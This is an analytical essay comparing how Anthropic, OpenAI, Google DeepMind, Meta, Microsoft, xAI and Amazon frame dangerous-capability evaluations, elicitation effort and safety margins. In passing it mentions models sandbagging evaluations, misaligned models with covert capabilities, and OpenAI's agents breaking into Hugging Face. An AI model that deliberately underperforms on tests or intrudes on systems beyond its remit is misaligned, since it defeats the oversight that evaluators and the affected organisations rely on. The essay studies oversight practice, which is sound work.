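Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers" on whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, Claude models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous,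 and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

More elicitation would have done little for this problem, because the models were already passing. It was unclear whether a model that passes can really help someone build a weapon. In AI research, Anthropic had more trouble with the rule-out test itself. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

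The 2026 rewrite made any single test less consequential. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk at an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the safeguards Anthropic plans as a company from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also declined to specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

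Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses the word "elicitation" only in the changelog entry explaining why Anthropic dropped the old rules. In the body, Anthropic promises only "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and report the results, and gives capability evaluations as one example of how to investigate. Its Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of the dangers from its models, must include evaluation results for each model covered, but Anthropic does not commit to disclosing how hard its staff tried to get those results. The policy also has no counterpart to OpenAI's clause that treats a test result as a lower bound. Anthropic no longer has to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below a threshold, and now only has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed one.

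The description of the attackers, by contrast, has become more exact. One weapons threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. A model crosses the second threshold if it lets the team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Evaluators could use that description as an elicitation standard by giving a test team similar money and expertise, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so.

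Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still quoted the wording of version 3.4 as current policy on 12 November 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering another update, intended to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

### Elicitation in the 2026 reports

By its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had moved from test scores to a survey of 16 staff members as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. It relied on the survey because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of the autonomy evaluations, meaning that it scored too close to the maximum for them to be informative.

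The survey partly accounted for later gains, since it covered the next three months and allowed for modest improvements to scaffolding or tools. People who work with a model every day may also know its weaknesses better than a benchmark can show. But opinions don't provide a score to which evaluators could add an elicitation gap, and 16 employees are a small group with a stake in the result.

By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered capability gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites that month's report. Anthropic also wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

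In May, Anthropic had changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that provides significant uplift comes close to the old wording, so the change may have decided the result. But the revision also broadened the threshold in one way. It now includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old version required potential damage far beyond that.

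In the August report, Anthropic begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists the chance that these capabilities are stronger than it believes among the limitations.

Anthropic publishes system cards with individual models to report the results of pre-release evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. It concludes overall that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. This comparison is sound only if both models were elicited equally well. Using the same setup for both may not guarantee that, since METR found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did best in different scaffolds.

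Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected a passage in the card that had given a limit of 1 million tokens, when the budget had been unlimited. The difference matters for judging whether a score is a lower bound.

For automated research, Anthropic has partly moved away from testing individual models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

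The second route largely avoids the elicitation gap because the relevant actor is Anthropic itself, whose staff already use the models with the best tools they have. The threshold also takes later gains into account by including expected progress. The pace of progress is hard to measure, however. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report. Anthropic had publicly described it only as less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

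### Reviewing a report and testing a model

Under version 3.4, Anthropic sends the Risk Report to one or more external reviewers, with only the redactions that the law requires, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, but the process does not require them to run the model.

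A reviewer can find a gap in a report's argument or notice that it omits the token limits, but would need access to the model to find out whether a better scaffold would have doubled a score. Outside evaluators such as AISI have obtained that access through separate arrangements. The policy does not require a Risk Report to describe the elicitation effort, so reviewers may also lack the information to judge that effort from the report alone.

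Reviewers have so far had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. METR received far more material for its review of automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. He accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Even this review relied on scores that Anthropic supplied, so any shortfall in Anthropic's elicitation would have carried over into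 METR's analysis.

The review is usually optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body alongside its board, can request one but had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web. A review is required when a report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent public readers from assessing its conclusions.

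It is unclear whether that condition now applies. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The duty to commission a review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic has not yet named one.

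## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI describes the attacker that its tests should match, treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capability, and counts a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. It has no counterpart to Anthropic's old 1% and 6× rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026)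 wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

### What the tests should match

Under the Preparedness Framework, evaluators should approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. The target is the high end of what OpenAI expects malicious users to achieve. Evaluators should use the system's highest-capability settings and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They should also test a version that rarely refuses tasks on safety grounds, even if OpenAI has to make a separate variant. With this version, they don't have to correct refusals run by run, as they would under METR's guidelines.

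To follow the instruction on scaffolds, evaluators have to compare several for each new model, because the best scaffold varies by model. OpenAI does not say how many they should try. It also does not set a token limit or a number of attempts, although both can change a score considerably.

OpenAI only partly defines the adversary. In biology, the High threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background, and the Critical threshold concerns experts. For cyberattacks, the 2025 thresholds describe what the model can do but don't specify who is using it. The 2026 document adds that a model in the middle tier would give substantial help to "small organizations". It doesn't specify these organizations' budgets, so an outsider cannot work out how many tokens or engineers a realistic test would need.

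OpenAI matches its elicitation effort to the access it expects attackers to have. It gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release, as it did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, quotes a broader promise from the original 2023 framework to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", and says OpenAI ignored it. The narrower wording may be more honest, but it overlooks the risk of theft. Anyone who stole the weights of an unreleased model could fine-tune it too, so testing without fine-tuning assumes that OpenAI can keep the weights secure.

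OpenAI addresses sandbagging separately, suggesting either an elicitation method that overcomes it or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. The rule-out test requires an upper bound, but OpenAI lists this only as a potential response, in an area it is still researching.

### Quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI uses scalable evaluations to keep up with its more frequent model releases. These are automated tests on stand-in tasks, and every covered model goes through them before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives take longer and provide further evidence. They can include probing by human experts, laboratory studies, or an outside assessment such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

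Staff compile the results of the scalable evaluations in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI mentions periodic deep dives to validate the scalable evaluations but does not say how often it runs them. A model that scores low because of poor elicitation could therefore go without the deep dive that would have exposed the problem.

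A low enough indicative threshold would guard against this. The hypothetical model from earlier scores 30% on a suite where 50% marks the dangerous capability, and its elicitation gap and later gains total 25 points. The model would pass as safe with an indicative threshold of 35% but get a closer look with one of 25%. The framework contains no rule for how far below the capability threshold the indicative one should be.

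OpenAI's framework covers, for example, incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output), but only those with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Staff may have to run the tests to find out whether a model meets that condition and is therefore covered.

### The lower-bound clause

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI repeats this statement almost word for word in the 2026 framework.

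AI Lab Watch objects that this is true but insufficient, since these evaluations are meant to put an upper bound on capabilities. An upper bound would require adding a safety buffer to the measured score, and OpenAI did not mention one in 2025. The critique also argues that a company unwilling to delay a release should keep a buffer rather than rush all its testing before launch.

A test result that is only a lower bound goes out of date as elicitation techniques improve, so the developer has to test again. In 2025 OpenAI promised to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". It also extended the framework to cover major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

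The 2026 document adds that OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on the most capable of its models subject to the EU AI Act. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code of Practice.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities is circular when the improvement comes from outside OpenAI. If someone publishes a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate at hacking, the weights stay the same, and OpenAI might learn of the improvement only by eliciting the model again. OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed, but it does not commit to running any. The exemption for an imminent successor is easier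 to defend, because attackers would presumably move to the better model unless its safeguards were much tighter.

OpenAI now also says it includes "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, which partly answers AI Lab Watch. It does not say how large these margins are. Its one example is that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

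### Doubt as a safety margin

This rule can serve the same purpose as a numerical buffer. Suppose evaluators estimate a model's capability at 40% on a suite where the threshold is 50%, after allowing for the elicitation gap and later gains. They represent their uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance that the model is over the threshold is about 11%. A committee that tolerates a 20% chance would clear the model, while one that tolerates only 5% would treat it as dangerous.

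In general, such a committee clears a model only if

**best estimate + *z* × standard deviation < capability threshold**

where *z* is about 0.84 for a tolerance of 20% and 1.64 for a tolerance of 5%. The middle term is the margin. These invented cases show its size in percentage points:

| Standard deviation | Margin at 20% tolerance | Margin at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 13 |
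| 16 | 13 | 26 |

The margin grows with the evaluators' uncertainty, unlike a fixed buffer such as Anthropic's 6×. A developer that elicits carefully can use a smaller margin, and one that elicits hastily should need a larger one. This is a good incentive as long as the evaluators know how uncertain they are, but a team that has tried one scaffold for two days may sincerely believe that little is left to find.

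Neither OpenAI framework sets a tolerance, or a minimum amount of time, staff or computation for elicitation. Such a minimum would at least have given the estimate of uncertainty some basis. OpenAI also writes that some tests can help rule a capability out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has the capability. The Safety Advisory Group has to settle such cases by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

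### GPT-5.3-Codex

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in this area but below High. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out.

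OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The safeguards are the same under either description, but the system card is the better source for what the decision shows about the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains what the decision meant in practice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and it uses automated classifiers to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. Being wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have done the company little harm, so the case is a weak test of whether it would act on doubt when a mistake could harm it more.

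### Astra

The Critical threshold is far higher. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before, drawing on expert assessments as well as test results. OpenAI compared the decision to the steps it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching High capability in biology.

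The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a weaker use of the rule than in February, when doubt alone had been enough to trigger the High safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and let other work continue. It told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

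OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had begun to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covered.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the test material in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 newer, high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered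 two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack.

Experts also directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file, Astra's attack escaped the sandbox that confines web pages and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. The published benchmark results come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a tier for defensive security work, not the default configuration. This fits the instruction to test a version that rarely refuses, although a version for defenders might still refuse some of an attacker's requests.

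The results of an outside evaluation were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on its CyScenarioBench test rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular also set challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited multiple previously unknown vulnerabilities, but it did not solve most of the Medium and Hard challenges or any of the Elite ones.

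These failures give only lower bounds on Astra's capabilities, so they do not refute the Critical designation. The wording of the threshold leaves more room for dispute, because one browser, one operating system and a few other flaws do not obviously amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to use judgement both to declare Astra Critical and, earlier, to decide that it could not rule this out.

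OpenAI could act after a few days of testing because the early results were strong. A few days of weak results would have been poor grounds for clearing a model, but neither framework forbids clearing one on that basis. The Astra decision is not evidence that OpenAI would hold back a low-scoring model because its own staff had too little time to elicit the model's capabilities.

### Who decides when doubt is enough

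OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. AI Lab Watch expects that leadership would prevail if any of these bodies objected.

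*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Astra is the best reason to trust this process, because OpenAI accepted a finding that delayed parts of a flagship model for several weeks. But the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face weeks earlier, and the company was under heavy scrutiny. It might weigh the same doubt differently under less scrutiny.

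OpenAI could make its judgements easier to check, without adopting a numerical rule, by publishing the scaffolds, token budgets and staff time behind each decision. The Frontier Governance Framework already requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A much better scaffold is one such condition. OpenAI could also state in advance how large an improvement would undermine its case, which would give it a definite trigger for testing again.

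### The promised rewrite

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It also called for halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The appendix on safeguards covers only High. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, and its *Safety overview* (2026) still refers to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the framework contains no Critical standard that others could use to check this.

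OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework. The press described this as a rewrite, for example in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists plans for stronger monitoring, earlier alignment and security work, and more computation to understand how models reason and act. OpenAI did not mention elicitation effort when it described its plans.

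OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, so the elicitation rules of April 2025 remain in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment during research, alignment testing and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

Outside organisations may soon see more of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, introduces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's work from a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI says they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It is unclear whether they will also examine how hard OpenAI's staff try to elicit dangerous capabilities.

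## Frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind sets an alert below each dangerous level of capability so that its staff can prepare before a model reaches that level, whereas OpenAI leaves the size of its safety margin to a committee. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April, and the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, still listed it as the latest version in late July.

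### Early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without extra protections, a model at one of these levels could raise the risk of severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. That tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control, but not cyberattacks.

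The testing has four steps:

1. After a post-training run, staff typically check whether the new version of the model has materially improved. They look at its size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. An updated version gets one only if it has improved enough to undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
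3. In the full assessment, evaluators run "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threat scenarios. These measure how close the model is to each level.
4. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts, where needed, work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

The company can skip the full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if it would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a critical level.

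Evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". They aim to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, whereas OpenAI's instruction is to use the best scaffolds available now. But "seek" and "appropriate" commit the company to very little. The framework sets no token limit or number of attempts, and it does not mention fine-tuning for capability or testing a version that rarely refuses.

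Google DeepMind also describes the attacker only vaguely. Its weapons level concerns people with low to medium resources, and its cyber level doesn't describe the attacker. The company acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks the harm to innovation from tighter security would probably outweigh the benefit. It doesn't ask evaluators to elicit as much capability as such a state could from stolen weights.

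The company acknowledges that other actors may put far more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect others to put in much more effort than it does. It therefore also uses its own research progress as evidence, much as Anthropic does. One of its two levels for AI research applies only when a model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, so any warning before that happens has to come from the alert.

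### How low an alert has to be

Google DeepMind describes the alert thresholds in two ways that may conflict. They should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, but the glossary places them only "marginally earlier" than that level. Whether a marginal distance is enough depends on the elicitation gap, the rate of improvement and the time until the next test. If later gains build up evenly, the alert has to satisfy

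**alert ≤ capability threshold − elicitation gap − (monthly gain × months until the next test)**

The hypothetical model from earlier had a threshold of 50%, an elicitation gap of 10 points and later gains of 15 points in six months, or 2.5 points a month. These are the highest alerts that would still give warning in time:

| Months until the next test | With a 10-point gap | With no gap |
|---|---|---|
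| 3 | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 35% |
| 12 | 10% | 20% |

An alert at 45% would be too late in every case. With a 10-point gap, a capable attacker could already exceed the threshold on the day of the test. Even with no gap, the alert would give only two months' warning.

Google DeepMind gives no figures for its alerts and no fixed interval between assessments, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its real tests. The company may test more often or move the alerts if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. It may also update an alert after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. Such an update is sensible when a test turns out to be easier than expected, but the same rule lets the company raise the alert threshold whenever staff make that judgement, and the framework does not commit it to publishing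 the old and new values.

A better scaffold from outside the company would not automatically lead to a new assessment either, because the rule for updated versions concerns changes to the model. Monitoring after release might reveal the improvement, but the company promises further analysis only "as appropriate". Staff can explicitly consider later improvements when they judge whether safeguards are adequate, but this step applies only to models that have already reached a critical or tracked level. The company deems the risk from any other model acceptable.

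The framework has had four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The changelog gives only dates for the first three. For version 3.1, it lists the new tier, stronger security and more detail on risk management, but no change to the testing interval or the buffer. Anthropic explains in its changelog why it dropped its numerical rules, but Google DeepMind's changelog does not show whether its margin has grown or shrunk over two years. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the latest version an improvement but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

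### Meta's rules for each kind of release

Meta, which has released model weights for years, makes elicitation effort depend on how it plans to release a model. The current rules are in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called this version more rigorous than the February 2025 version.

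Meta widened its definition of a dangerous model, which now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one. But it also softened the consequences, changing the instruction at the highest level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Its rules on elicitation, though, are more specific than Google DeepMind's.

In cybersecurity, Meta has three levels of effort:

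- For internal use and continued development, evaluators test the base model.
- For Meta's own apps and for access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model), they add scaffolding and relevant tools.
- For open weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning, they also fine-tune the model.

Across all risk areas, Meta says that its elicitation "may" include fine-tuning on relevant tasks and testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If Meta is considering an open release, it "will" train the model in the relevant domain to try to find the upper bound of its capabilities. For tests of agents, evaluators must provide a scaffold optimised for the task and check the transcripts for failures that are spurious or easy to fix. This is close to METR's procedure, though Meta does not say how to count such failures.

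Like OpenAI's rule, the lightest tier doesn't account for theft of model weights. Meta does consider such theft when deciding whether a model is at the highest level for chemical and biological weapons, but its cyber rules for internal models don't call for the extra elicitation that a thief could do.

Meta also promises to give agents a "generous token budget", up to the model's maximum context length or the point where performance levels off. The context-length limit may be less generous than it sounds. For example, a run limited to a 1-million-token context gets a fiftieth of the 50 million tokens in AISI's cyber tests. A scaffold that manages the model's memory can continue well past a single context window. Stopping when performance levels off is better, but as McFadyen and colleagues warned, a plateau can also come from poor memory handling.

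### Meta's numerical cyber threshold

Meta sets an unusually precise threshold for ruling out high cyber risk. It starts with simple "capture the flag" exercises and measures pass@10, the probability that the model solves an exercise at least once in ten attempts. If the model stays below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that it does not pose a high risk. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and does not deploy it until evaluators have tested it on harder challenges.

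With independent attempts at equally hard exercises, a pass@10 of 75% corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have a pass@10 of about 40% and would easily be judged safe, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

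The rule may still be strict enough, because the exercises are much easier than a real attack. They involve a single target with minimal defences, and a model that struggles with them will probably fail against a company's network. This difference in difficulty is Meta's safety margin. The rule's reliability therefore depends on how accurately Meta has judged the difference, which is hard to check from a score.

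Meta's standard for the harder challenges is "reliable and consistent success", but its example sets a lower threshold than that phrase suggests. A model can count as high-risk if it completes one realistic attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts without setting off the standard defences.

### Later tools and modified models

Meta tests models with "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" and makes no explicit allowance for tools that appear later. Open releases get more elicitation than closed ones but no larger margin for later gains, even though Meta cannot withdraw the weights once they are released. Domain-specific training could reveal some of those gains in advance, but not those from a scaffold invented two years later.

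Meta assumes that a model keeps its risk rating after minor fine-tuning, scaffolding or tool integration, even when these changes increase dangerous capabilities. The modified model needs at least equivalent safeguards, but not a new report. This works if the original score was far below the threshold, but if it was close, several minor changes could together take the model past it without any of them requiring a new report.

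Meta publishes a new report when it releases a version with significant changes, such as new agent scaffolding that materially increases capabilities. It also updates the existing report when circumstances materially change its risk assessment. One of its examples is moving a model from closed to open release. Updating the report in that case is an important safeguard because the tests for a closed release may not have included fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, however, Meta can only use an update to warn people about what others have done with them.

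Meta suggests handling the elicitation gap differently for robots and other physical systems, where its tests are still at an early stage. It could test with publicly available scaffolds and assume that anyone with a much better private scaffold could also build a specialised model. That assumption may hold for a state, but it fails once someone publishes or sells the private scaffold.

Meta's strongest commitment is that the preparedness reports accompanying its frontier releases will describe the elicitation, the time and resources spent, and the access evaluators had. Anthropic does not promise this for its Risk Reports. If Meta does not redact this information, reviewers could use it to judge whether a low score reflects the model's limited capability or insufficient elicitation.

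### Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, contains the clearest rule about attackers. Evaluators should extrapolate the resources they use for elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat scenario. Reviewers questioned this clause in 2025, and Microsoft still does not list budgets or staff numbers, but it does describe some actors' skills, such as those of a PhD-level expert who wants to develop a novel weapon.

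The techniques include fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, or using prompts, tools and groups of cooperating agents to improve its performance. The "or" is a loophole because a team could build an excellent scaffold without fine-tuning, or fine-tune without building a scaffold, while an attacker with the weights could do both.

These requirements apply only to Microsoft's deeper assessment. Staff first run general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, planning and software engineering to decide which models need one. Microsoft repeats this screening at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, and is the only one of these developers to set a regular interval for that purpose. But the screening has no elicitation standard, so it could miss a capable model that is poorly elicited, as could OpenAI's scalable evaluations.

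Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment if the model's risk profile materially changes, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. The term "safety buffer" appears in a heading, but the text below it only commits Microsoft to testing the model again with its safeguards in place and to pausing if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Microsoft does not say how far a score should be from a threshold.

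In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations and tests of its models as agents in cybersecurity. The framework has no rule about how hard evaluators must try to elicit capabilities or whose resources they should match. It names insiders and state-sponsored groups among the threat actors that xAI's security measures should address, but does not apply this list of actors to capability tests.

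xAI conducts a full risk assessment at least once a year and may run smaller evaluations after triggers such as a model update or a serious incident. xAI applies a "margin of security", but gives no size and does not say whether it covers later improvements. The company may have become less specific. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) said that it outlined quantitative thresholds, but the June version contains none.

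Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon uses "maximal capability evaluations" to try to find the outer bounds of what a model can do, and it expects to need more than one evaluation in most cases. It tests deployed models again before major updates that could meaningfully improve their underlying capabilities. This trigger depends on a change to the model, as does Google DeepMind's rule for updated versions.

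### The frameworks compared

"Silent" in this table means that the framework has no rule on the point.

| Developer | Techniques | Whose resources tests must match | Margin for later gains | When tests are repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolding, more computation and "other augmentations" | Silent, though the weapons level concerns actors with low to medium resources | Alerts "marginally" below critical levels, with no figures | For new frontier models and materially improved versions; no fixed interval |
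| Meta | Optimised scaffolds, generous token budgets and, for open weights, training in the relevant domain | No set resources; effort depends on the access outsiders will have | Silent on future tools | Near the end of training and after significant changes; no fixed interval |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning, or prompts, scaffolds and tools | The actors in each threat scenario | A "safety buffer" with no size | Screening at least every six months; deeper assessment after material changes |
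| xAI | Silent on elicitation, though cyber tests use agents | Silent | A "margin of security" with no size | Full assessment at least yearly; smaller tests after triggers |
| Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations" using several methods | Not assessed | Not assessed | Before major updates |

None of the first four developers gives a number for the margin. Microsoft has the best rule for choosing the attacker, and Meta has the most detailed rules for the elicitation work. A framework that combined the two would be considerably stronger than any of the four developers' frameworks, but it would still need a forecast of later gains. Only Google DeepMind's alerts come close to providing one.

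METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers policies from twelve developers. In the March 2025 edition, METR emphasised that newer policies had the same components as the first three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks in the table are also broadly alike, since their developers all test for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards, but there are large differences in elicitation, such as those between Microsoft and xAI. METR last updated the comparison on 9 December 2025, before Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their current versions.

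The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses AI companies' safety practices and takes the newer versions of their frameworks into account. It concludes that the frameworks have become fuller but still have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Meta's cyber threshold is quantitative, but even it has no numerical allowance for later gains.

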